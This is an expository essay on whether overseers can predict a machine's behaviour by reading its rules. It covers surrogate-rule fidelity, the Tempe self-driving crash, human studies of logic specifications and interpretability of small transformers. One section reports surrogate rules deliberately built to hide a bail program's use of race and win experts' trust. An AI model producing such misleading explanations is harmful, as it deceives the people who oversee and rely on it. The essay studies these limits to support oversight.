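Researchers usually judge surrogate rules by their fidelity. For rules R, a model F and a source of inputs D, this is

fidelity = P(R(x) = F(x)), with x drawn at random from D

A fidelity figure means little without D. Suppose the warehouse cart brakes only for reflections, and an engineer fits a surrogate rule that says it brakes for anything within five metres. The test data contain 10,000 encounters at that range:

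| Person ahead | Encounters | Rule and cart agree |
|---|---|---|
| Worker in a reflective vest | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| Visitor in a dark coat | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 |

The cart misses 100 of the workers because their vests are dirty. The rule's fidelity is 98 per cent, but it is wrong about every visitor. On an open day when half the people are visitors, its fidelity would fall to 49.5 per cent.

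Fidelity therefore has the same weakness as a test score, although it is easier to measure. Engineers can check whether the rules and the model agree on any input they can think of, because they don't need to know the right answer. But a method like Ming and colleagues' generates cases that resemble the training data, so it would rarely produce a visitor if the data contained almost none.

One improvement is to report fidelity for each rule separately, as Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) do in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*. This would expose the problem if one of the surrogate rules were specifically about people without reflections. But in the example, a single rule covers everyone within five metres, so its fidelity is also 98 per cent.

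For machines that act, high fidelity doesn't guarantee a similar outcome either. *MoËT* (2019), a later study that compares its own method with VIPER, uses reward to measure how well the imitator performs and fidelity to measure how closely it matches the original. Bastani and colleagues prove that an imitator with higher fidelity can earn less reward. In a version of their example, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor with ten positions on each side. The network moves the robot nine steps left, then through a door to a prize worth 33 points. An imitator that always goes left agrees with the network in 10 of the 11 positions it passes through, but it misses the door and earns nothing. One that always goes right agrees in only 1 of 11, but reaches another prize worth 32.5 points. Someone who used the first imitator to predict the network would get almost every step right but wrongly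 expect the network to earn nothing.

### Simplified networks in unfamiliar cases

Researchers often simplify a network before studying its inner workings, but the simplified version may behave differently from the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this difference on new kinds of input in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

Researchers trained small language models on strings of brackets, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]", so the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets, and about 75 per cent accurate when the nesting went deeper than in training.

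The researchers then simplified the part of the model that looks back for the open bracket, so that it represented each position with as few as four numbers. On familiar arrangements, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time. On unfamiliar ones, it often failed where the original succeeded, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the original model. The simplified model seems to have kept track of whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost the finer detail that the original needed for harder strings.

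Another simplification made the model attend to only one earlier bracket instead of several. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have expected the original to handle some strings that it gets wrong.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that they had trained to predict the next character in Java programs. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In the worst case, simplifying one component reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java programs with deeper nesting, so high fidelity on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence of high fidelity on another.

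These models are old and tiny by current standards, and the simplified versions were not rules that a person could just read. But the refusal feature that Lee and colleagues discussed in 2026 shows that the difficulty persists in newer models.

### Accurate rules that mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?* that surrogate rules can mislead even when they match the model on every case in the data. Suppose a bail program uses race, and in the records everyone from one district belongs to one racial group and everyone from the other district belongs to another. Rules that use district instead of race will have 100 per cent fidelity on those records, but will fail for anyone whose race and district don't fit the pattern.

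To test how people respond, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a program for bail decisions that used race and gender. One of its rules classed an African American man who paid no rent as risky. They then used a learning algorithm to find readable rules that imitated the program. They set up the search to exclude race and gender and to favor facts that people would expect to matter, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program if they saw these rules than if they saw the program itself.

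The study measured trust, so it doesn't show how well the experts would have predicted the program's decisions. The researchers also set out to mislead, unlike most people who fit surrogate rules. But surrogate rules can also mislead by accident, as in Rudin's example, where the rules used race and the model did not. Such accidents depend on correlations in the data, not on the kind of model, so they are as much a problem now as they were in 2019.

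A judge who believed the surrogate rules would expect the same decision for two defendants who differed only in race, and could be wrong. An auditor could discover such an error without seeing the rules, by running the same paired test as for the bank's lending program. Testing is the only way to find out whether a prediction made from reading surrogate rules is right.

### Readable rules with learned terms

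Engineers can avoid these problems by letting the readable rules make the decisions. But the words in the rules may still not mean what they appear to mean. The Pong tree received nearly exact positions from the game's memory, whereas a machine with a camera has to learn to recognise a "person".

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes concept bottleneck models as two parts in sequence. An encoder turns the input into values for concepts that people have named, and a classifier turns those values into a decision. In principle, someone who knows the concepts and can read the classifier can predict what the machine will do.

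A concept's score can also carry information about other things, though, which researchers call information leakage. Suppose a cart's encoder gives "person ahead" a score from 0 to 1, and the cart should brake only for people who are close. In a well-lit warehouse, people nearby score about 0.95 and people far away about 0.7, because nearby people are easier to recognise. The classifier learns to brake when the score is above 0.9. A reader would take this to mean "brake if there is definitely a person ahead", but the rule works because the score tracks distance. In dim light, a person three metres away might score 0.7, so the cart would not brake even though the encoder had recognised a person.

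A leak can be measured in bits. Suppose nobody is ahead in half of the recorded moments, someone is far away in a quarter, and someone is close in the remaining quarter. Predicting whether the cart should brake then takes 0.81 bits per moment. Knowing whether a person is there provides 0.31 bits, while the score provides all 0.81, so the leak is 0.5 bits. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind to define leakage about the task, and warns that predicting the concepts accurately does not guarantee an effective bottleneck.

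Leakage also depends on how the model is trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes one arrangement in which the classifier learns from yes-or-no labels supplied by people, so it cannot learn to exploit the encoder's scores. In two others, the classifier learns from the scores themselves and can learn to exploit them. Another remedy is to round each score to yes or no, as some models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), which treats leakage as a form of shortcut learning, reports that rounding weakens leakage but does not eliminate it.

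A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the task in four designs, with one training run of each. The standard design scored 0.0523, and two more elaborate ones scored 0.0982 and 0.1084. The fourth scored only 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a reader would have learned less about its decisions from its concepts than with any of the other designs.

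Other designs use both the concepts and a side channel from the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that closing this channel can make such a model much less accurate. Before relying on such a model's rules, a reader needs to know how much its decisions depend on information that bypasses them.

### The Tempe crash

A fatal accident shows how much can depend on the labels that a machine's rules receive. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, KPBS (2019) reported, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later published the rules by which the car predicted how other road users would move. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, they worked roughly as follows:

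- If an object in a traffic lane is a vehicle or a bicycle, expect it to continue along the lane.
- If the object is unknown, or "other", treat it as stationary and ignore it unless it is in the car's path.
- If it is a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, don't assume that they intend to cross. Predict their path from their movement, as long as they keep the label "pedestrian".
- If an object's label changes, disregard its earlier positions.

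The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but never labelled her a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
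| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Another rule then held back the car's brakes for one second, as it did in any emergency, to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During that second, the car checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over. If the car still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits, it was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel.

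The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a video. It also lists Uber's poor procedures for assessing risk, among other things, as contributing to the crash.

Someone reading the rule about pedestrians could have seen that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. They couldn't have predicted the crash from that rule alone, because the car could still have worked out the path of someone it consistently labelled a pedestrian. The rule about changing labels was more dangerous. A careful reader could infer from it that each time an object's label changed, the car would lose track of where the object had been heading. But nothing in the rules suggests that a woman with a bicycle would be labelled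 a vehicle, then a bicycle, then an unknown object. Engineers would have had to test the system that assigned the labels to learn that.

The braking rule is easier to assess on paper. The car could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and its deceleration could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The brakes therefore needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted deceleration. A reader could conclude that, even without the one-second wait, the car would not brake hard for a person it recognised as a hazard only 1.2 seconds before impact, and that avoiding a crash would depend on the operator.

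Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times, and its records of earlier crashes in self-driving mode, which covered all its test locations since September 2016, include none in which a car struck a pedestrian. Even if those 50,000 trips had been independent trials of the same software, the 3/n rule would only have put an upper bound of about one in 17,000 trips on the rate of such collisions. The trips also show little about what the car would have done alone, since operators could take over. Uber already knew that people cross between crosswalks, because its operators had occasionally encountered them and were trained for the hazard. Reading the rules would have shown what the car was likely to do about them.

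The investigators who traced the crash to these rules already knew what had happened, so their success doesn't show that a reader would have picked out the same rules beforehand. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer held back the brakes. Uber reported that when it ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash, the car recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the moment of impact. That version also labelled Herzberg correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new rules rather than better recognition.

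## Can people work out what the rules imply?

The Tempe investigators had hindsight. To test whether people can foresee trouble from rules alone, researchers give volunteers a set of rules, ask what follows from them, and count the right answers. Volunteers have done well on some of these tasks and badly on others. They found it hard to judge everything that a set of rules permits, which is the task closest to an overseer's job.

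### Reading "always" and "eventually"

Two of the main experiments use signal temporal logic, whose operators G ("always") and F ("eventually") each have a time window. G requires a condition to hold at every step in its window, and F requires it to hold at least once.

Neither operator demands anything outside its window, which is easy to forget. In an invented game, a robot starts in column 0, row 4 of a grid, and at each step it moves one square or waits. It wins by reaching a flag in column 8, row 4 within 20 steps. A guard stands still in column 5, row 1 and catches the robot if it comes within one square. The designer writes:

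G[0,10](row ≥ 3) AND F[0,20](column = 8 AND row = 4)

The formula requires the robot to stay in row 3 or higher from step 0 to step 10 and to reach the flag by step 20. Row 3 is two rows away from the guard, so the robot is safe there. Someone who checks the formula by imagining the robot's route will probably picture it rolling straight along row 4 to the flag, arriving at step 8. That path satisfies both clauses and wins.

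The specification also permits a path in which the robot waits for four steps, then moves five squares right and one down, reaching column 5, row 3 at step 10. At step 11 it moves down to row 2, next to the guard. The first clause has expired by then, so nothing forbids the move. The robot can still reach the flag by step 16, which satisfies the second clause, but the guard has already caught the robot. This one path is enough to invalidate the specification.

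The fault is that the safety clause ends at step 10, while the robot has until step 20 to reach the flag. Extending the safety clause to step 20 would fix it. So would moving the deadline to step 10, because the game ends when the robot reaches the flag. Each clause looks sensible on its own, so to find the fault a reader has to compare the numbers in the two clauses and work out what the robot could do between steps 10 and 20.

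### Judging every path at once

Siu and colleagues gave their capture-the-flag problems to 62 adults, recruited from a pool of public volunteers and from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops such logics. Each participant practised with feedback, then judged 30 problems drawn at random from a set of 60. For each problem, they chose one of three answers: every permitted path wins, no path can satisfy the specification, or some permitted path loses. They earned more for each correct answer.

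Participants averaged 13.6 right answers out of 30, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would score about 33 per cent. But half of the specifications in the set were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect about 50 per cent, more than the participants' average.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to how often they were right, so the symbols in the formulas were not the main obstacle. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, though there was a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex specifications. Even the longest specification had only 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues point out that most real robots would need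 far more complicated rules.

Participants also leaned towards approving specifications. Most of their answers were right when the specification was valid, but most were wrong when it permitted a losing path. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped once they had found one winning path, like a reader of the invented game who pictured only the straight route.

This bias makes human review a weaker safeguard than the average score suggests. In a made-up example, a reviewer receives 100 specifications, 10 of them dangerous, and approves 80 per cent of the sound ones and 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. The reviewer approves 72 sound specifications and 6 dangerous ones, and rejects 18 sound ones. About 8 per cent of the approved specifications are dangerous, only slightly less than the 10 per cent before review.

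A second opinion from an expert would not necessarily help. People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Letting the most confident expert decide would therefore do little to prevent mistakes. Siu and colleagues add that people in this field seldom check specifications by hand and may need different training to do it well.

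Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal logic as interpretable. They found 25, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors. Twenty-two cited no social science to support the claim, and the other three cited some but did not use it in their methods.

Some older experiments tested how people with at least some training read formal logic. Vinter and colleagues studied computer scientists trained in a specification language called Z, and found that they often fell back on the mental shortcuts people use with ordinary language, especially when a formula mentioned things from the real world. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make rules readable by using familiar words, because a variable called "person" may lead readers to assume things that the rule doesn't say. In another study, by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students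 taking a course on specification interpreted the symbols of Z correctly 89 per cent of the time, but logical implications only 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent.

Checking a single path seems easier than judging all of them. Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers whether one given path satisfied a formula in a related logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher scores than in their own experiment. But Greenman's participants all knew the logic and had only two answers to choose from, which may explain some of the difference. Like Siu's participants, they had more trouble when the right answer was no.

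### Drawing the paths

If people approve a specification because they have considered too few paths, making them draw some might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this with 55 adults and a similar game, in which a robot has 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one square of stationary opponents. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only gave answers. The other two had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. All these paths were supposed to obey the specification, and for one of the two groups, a program rejected any that did not.

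| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and together they averaged 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their scores. However, each group had only 13 to 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who had given up. The five-point gap between the top and bottom rows has a margin of error of about 11 points, so drawing may help by a useful amount or not at all.

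The drawings are more informative than the scores. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification, some because the person was off by one step and others because the person had ignored whole clauses. This is to be expected if people find the notation hard. But when a specification was invalid, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They understood the formula well enough to produce examples but still approved a specification that allowed a loss. The exercise may have encouraged this, because three winning paths counted as grounds for approval even though they show almost nothing about the other paths.

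One participant described a more promising method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." In the invented game, a reader using this method would soon ask when the robot may first go near the guard, which leads to the clause that ends at step 10. Hurley and colleagues make two suggestions that they did not test. Lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants might do better at this than logicians, because they look for loopholes for a living. A computer could also show readers the borderline cases, much as a model checker prints the path to a collision.

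Unlike Siu and colleagues, they did not find that participants were significantly worse at judging invalid specifications than valid ones, so the approval bias did not clearly reappear. Confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy, since no group was significantly more confident when its answers were right.

It would be wrong to read the two averages, 45 and 65 per cent, as an improvement of 20 points. A rough correction for guessing divides the score above chance by the room above chance:

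(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

This correction gives about 0.18 for the first experiment, where chance was one in three, and 0.30 for the second, where it was one in two. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.12, but the two figures still don't measure the same thing. The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly, whereas participants in the first experiment favoured "valid". They also had to say why a specification was invalid. Someone who answered that no path could satisfy it, when in fact some path lost, scored nothing, but would have been right in the second experiment. The second experiment's specifications were longer (43 to 97 symbols, compared with 17 to 49), but spelled out "always" and "eventually" as words. The second experiment also excluded people who gave up, which probably raised its average, because such people usually score badly.

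### Applying rules to one case

Readable rules look more useful when the task is to work out one output for one case. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested what makes such rules easy or hard to use. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble rules a program might learn, and made them about imaginary aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One rule, in plain English, is that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding on a sunny day, should get either spices or both vegetables and grains. A parallel version used patients and drugs instead of aliens and foods.

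Participants did three tasks. In the first, they read the rules and some facts about an alien and chose a recommendation. In the second, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the third, the researchers changed one fact about the alien, and participants said whether this changed the answer. This is a form of counterfactual simulation, except that people had the rules in front of them. Each question concerned a different alien, so every case was new.

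Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines in the rules, the length of the lines, how often the same terms recurred, and the number of "cognitive chunks", meaning newly defined concepts. For example, a cart's rules might first define an obstacle as "anything that is closer than five metres and taller than ten centimetres", then use the word "obstacle" in every later line. This makes the later lines shorter, but the reader has one more idea to keep in mind. Chunks can also save effort, since people find the letters CIAFBINSA easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

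In the experiments, cognitive chunks affected people's performance more than repeated terms did, consistently across the three tasks and two settings. A designer who wants people to follow a set of rules should therefore worry more about how many concepts the rules introduce than about how often they repeat terms. Everyone in the study had rules to read, so the study compares some rules with others and does not measure how much people gain from having rules at all.

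Some other studies that Lage and colleagues mention found that the form of the rules mattered. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people judging credit applications were more accurate with decision tables than with other kinds of readable model. Lakkaraju and colleagues found in 2016 that people described parts of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately with a set of independent rules than with an ordered list, in which a reader must check that no earlier rule applies. These results are compatible with the finding that format made no difference in capture-the-flag, because a better layout can help a reader find the line that covers one applicant, but a person judging a whole specification needs all the lines in any layout.

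Donald Michie wanted machines to teach people. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) recounts that he called a learning system "strong" if it could communicate what it had learned in a form people understand, and "ultra-strong" if this also improved people's own performance. The second standard is useful because it measures what people can do after reading the rules, rather than whether the rules look clear. In 2021, Ai and colleagues proposed a way to measure the benefit of a machine's explanation, and identified some explanations that were harmful. Baskar and colleagues conclude that putting an explanation into logic may not be enough to make it intelligible.

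They also describe a case in which a readable explanation worked well for an expert. A program checked chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19 by using neural networks to detect features such as cloudy patches in the lungs, then passing the results to a decision tree. For one patient, the first reason listed for ruling out Covid-19 was a low probability of such patches. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation did not mention a patch in the upper right lung that was consistent with the disease. The explanation showed the radiologist that the error came from a network, which had missed the patch before the tree made its decision. But the radiologist could compare the explanation with the X-ray, and was correcting an existing decision, which is easier than predicting one.

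Explanations that researchers fit to an existing model have also had mixed results. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds on text and tables of data, and found clear evidence of better predictions in only a few cases. One method that lists the most influential facts helped people predict a model's outputs for tables, and another that points to similar examples helped in counterfactual tests. People's ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them, so developers cannot replace such experiments with a survey asking users whether the rules are clear.

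### Following a tree without understanding it

A recent experiment shows that a test of this kind can establish little if it is poorly designed. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted decision trees to neural networks that play video games, then showed 50 people one of the trees, for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants had to infer which action the tree would choose in each of four situations. They also rated their trust in the tree.

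The tree was readable only in a limited sense. A neural network had compressed the picture on the screen into 16 numbers, called features, and nobody knows what any of them stands for. To choose a move, the tree might check whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, and then whether feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow these steps to the action at the end. But a person who saw a ghost approaching in the maze could not predict the tree's move without first running the network to get the numbers. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning and want to fix this in future work.

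Qian and colleagues had no comparison group, so the answers don't show whether the tree helped. The questions also don't match the published tree, which tests feature 13 first. The listed questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so a reader couldn't get past that first test, though participants may have had a different version. Qian and colleagues also cut the printed tree to three levels to make it legible, but they report the performance of the full tree. Someone who predicted every move correctly from the printed tree might still be wrong about what the full tree would do.

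In the team's spacecraft-landing game, the tree tests meaningful physical quantities, such as the speed of descent and the rate of rotation. A reader can see that the path for a fast descent ends with the main engine firing, and can apply this to a descent that nobody has tried. The team did not include this game in its experiment with people.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

The largest of these studies asked both whether people could predict a model and whether they noticed when it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model used two facts:

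price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model predicts a price of $840,000 for a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom. A second version of the model used six more facts, including the number of rooms and the distance to the subway, and was about equally accurate. For each version, some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, which made four groups in the first two experiments. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

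The first experiment went as follows:

1. In a training phase, participants saw ten apartments, each with the model's prediction and, after they had made their own estimate, the real price.
2. They then saw a new apartment and guessed what the model would predict.
3. They saw the model's actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 for twelve apartments. The first ten were ordinary, and the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

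People who could see the two-fact model predicted its output more accurately than the other groups did. This is good evidence that a short, visible rule helps people predict a model, and the result held in a second experiment that scaled the prices down to typical American levels. But with the eight-fact model, people who saw all the weights predicted its output less accurately than people who saw none. One possible reason is that some weights look wrong when they aren't. For example, the model subtracted money for each additional room, which offset the value it had already given to bedrooms and bathrooms.

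The prediction scores came from the ten ordinary apartments, but the last two apartments were closer to a novel situation. One was an invented apartment with 726 square feet, one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high, at about $1.5 million, because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom even when there is only one bedroom. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who had not seen the weights apparently assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account, so their guesses of its price were too low. People who had seen the weights of the two-fact model could work out its price by multiplying.

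Yet people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting this mistake. Their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated figure than those of people who had seen only predictions, and the same thing happened in the second experiment. For the other odd apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also estimated the price less accurately, and people who had no model did better than those who had one.

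Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for why people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting it. The numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Or people who had correctly predicted the model's price may have stayed close to it when they gave their own. The researchers tested these explanations in two more experiments. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting it. In the fourth, the researchers dropped the step in which people predict the model's price. The disadvantage of seeing the weights returned, so the second explanation can't account for all of it. The disadvantage largely disappeared for people who also saw a warning about the unusual combination of rooms.

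The fourth experiment included an even stranger apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The formula prices it at $1.14 million, but prices an ordinary one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment with more than twice the space (788 square feet) at $878,000. The first price is obviously too high when compared with the second, but participants had to notice this while looking at one apartment at a time.

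Other studies disagree about whether more detail is harmful. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical software in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much, while short explanations or none prevented that over-reliance but reduced trust. In another study they cite, more complete explanations helped people understand accurately how a recommendation program worked. Both results fit the apartment experiments if understanding how a model works and spotting its mistakes are separate skills.

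The researchers themselves used the formula to find the model's weakness. They saw from the weights that the model would overprice extra bathrooms and designed the strange apartments accordingly. They remark that this would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. The participants who saw the two-fact model had the same information, but they were trying to price apartments for a payment of $1 to $2.50, while the researchers were looking for cases where the model would fail.

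### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Size of the rules | Cases | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | judge whether every permitted path wins | 17 to 49 symbols | new | same rules in other formats | 45% correct, no significant difference between formats |
| Hurley and colleagues | judge whether every permitted path wins | 43 to 97 symbols | new | people who drew no paths | 66–67% correct with drawing, 62% without |
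| Lage and colleagues | apply rules to one case | varied | new, imaginary | other versions of the rules | new concepts mattered more than repeated terms |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | predict the model's price | 2 or 8 facts | new, ordinary | people who saw only predictions | best with 2 visible weights, worst with 8 |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | correct the model's price | 2 or 8 facts | new, unusual | people who saw only predictions | people who saw weights did worse in three of four experiments |
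| Qian and colleagues | trace one action through a tree | 3 levels, as printed | typical of the game | none | no baseline for judging the answers |

The number of behaviours a reader has to consider probably explains most of the conflict. Pricing one apartment from a two-fact formula takes only two multiplications, one addition and one subtraction. To judge a specification, a reader has to search through paths that nobody has listed, and the combinations grow too quickly for a person to check them all. This suggests that an overseer can expect to predict what a machine will do in a particular situation from short rules, but shouldn't rely on reading alone to tell whether it could ever do something harmful.

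The size of the rules matters too, though the experiments don't establish a threshold. Showing people two weights helped them predict the model, while showing them eight made their predictions worse. Length had no significant effect in the logic experiments, but even the short specifications there were hard, which may have hidden any effect.

A reader's purpose may matter as much as either of these. The participants who imagined the robot's intended route or priced apartments one by one were not looking for failures, whereas the researchers who designed the strange apartments and the people who found the shortcut in the Pong agent's tree were. Both groups who looked for failures also knew far more about their models than a volunteer does after a short introduction, so these cases cannot separate the effect of purpose from that of expertise. The pneumonia researchers gave their rules to doctors,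 but none of the experiments in the table gave rules to specialists in the subject the rules were about. The experts in the logic experiments specialized in logic.

Of these studies, only the apartment experiments come close to comparing people who read a model's rules with people who saw only its test results. The groups without weights saw ten predictions next to the real prices. Compared with them, readers of the short formula were better at predicting the model's output but worse at noticing that it was wrong. The comparison understates what testing can reveal, because these people could not choose their own tests. Someone allowed to enter two apartments that differed only by a bathroom would have seen at once that the model added $350,000 for it. They would need more trials to learn whether a third bathroom adds as much as a second, or whether the amount depends on the number of bedrooms,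 both of which can be read from the formula.

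## Can the rules inside a neural network be read well enough to predict it?

A neural network also runs on a formula, and anyone with a copy of the network can print it. But eight visible weights were too many to help people in the apartment experiments, and the smallest networks in this section have about 53,000. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability therefore look for shorter descriptions of what groups of weights do. These descriptions explain how the network itself works, while surrogate rules imitate its outputs. An overseer needs the descriptions to hold for inputs unlike the ones researchers used to develop them.

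### Attention heads and ablation

The networks discussed here are transformers, the type behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into pieces called tokens and processes them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. At each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1. Suppose a model must continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". A head that puts 0.8 of its attention on "keys" carries forward information from the plural noun that makes "are" correct.

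Researchers can print these shares for any input, but the shares don't show whether the network uses the information. To find out, they ablate (disable) the head, for example by forcing it to spread its attention equally over all the tokens it can reach. If the model now writes "is", the head was helping. If nothing changes, either the head wasn't contributing or another part of the network can do the same job.

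### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to answer yes or no to strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules:

- Counting: answer yes if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- Nesting: answer yes if, in addition, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

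If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j, counting requires o(n) = c(n) for a string of n brackets. Nesting also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j. The rules disagree about the string)( :

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Opened minus closed | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

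The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule gives yes. But the nesting rule gives no, because the first three brackets include more closing brackets than opening ones.

The researchers kept strings on which the two rules disagree out of the training data. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules, like (()), and half satisfied neither, like )). Every network got at least 99 per cent right on further strings of these kinds, but those results fit either rule. The researchers then gave each network 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects them all, and one that follows the counting rule accepts them all.

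The networks differed in number of layers, training settings and random starting weights. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned nesting, and 61 of them accepted every new string. Two-layer networks tended towards nesting, while three-layer networks could tend towards either nesting or counting. Across all the networks, 66 applied the counting rule without exception, and only three followed nesting perfectly by rejecting all 1,000 strings.

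### Reading the attention patterns

Each network gives its answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues looked at how the heads divide their attention there. They called a position a violation if there are more closing than opening brackets up to and including it. In the familiar string ())), the third and fourth positions are violations. Suppose a head gives the four brackets 0.05, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.40 of its attention. Any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.35 separates the violations from the other positions, so the head tracks violations on this string. A head would also track violations if it gave them the smallest shares. They called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80 per cent of the relevant familiar strings.

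A network that only counts doesn't need to mark where a string goes wrong, so a hierarchical head, which does mark this, suggests that its network follows nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

The researchers also tested the sign on networks they had set aside, and compared it with two other predictors. The table gives each predictor's AUC for telling nesting networks from the others. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Weight decay is a training setting that pushes weights towards zero.

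| What the predictor uses | Settings seen before | New combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing a network's settings was more useful than looking inside it when other networks with the same settings were available for comparison. When the combination of settings was new, knowing the settings was little better than guessing, but the internal signs still helped. Someone overseeing a new kind of machine is in the second situation.

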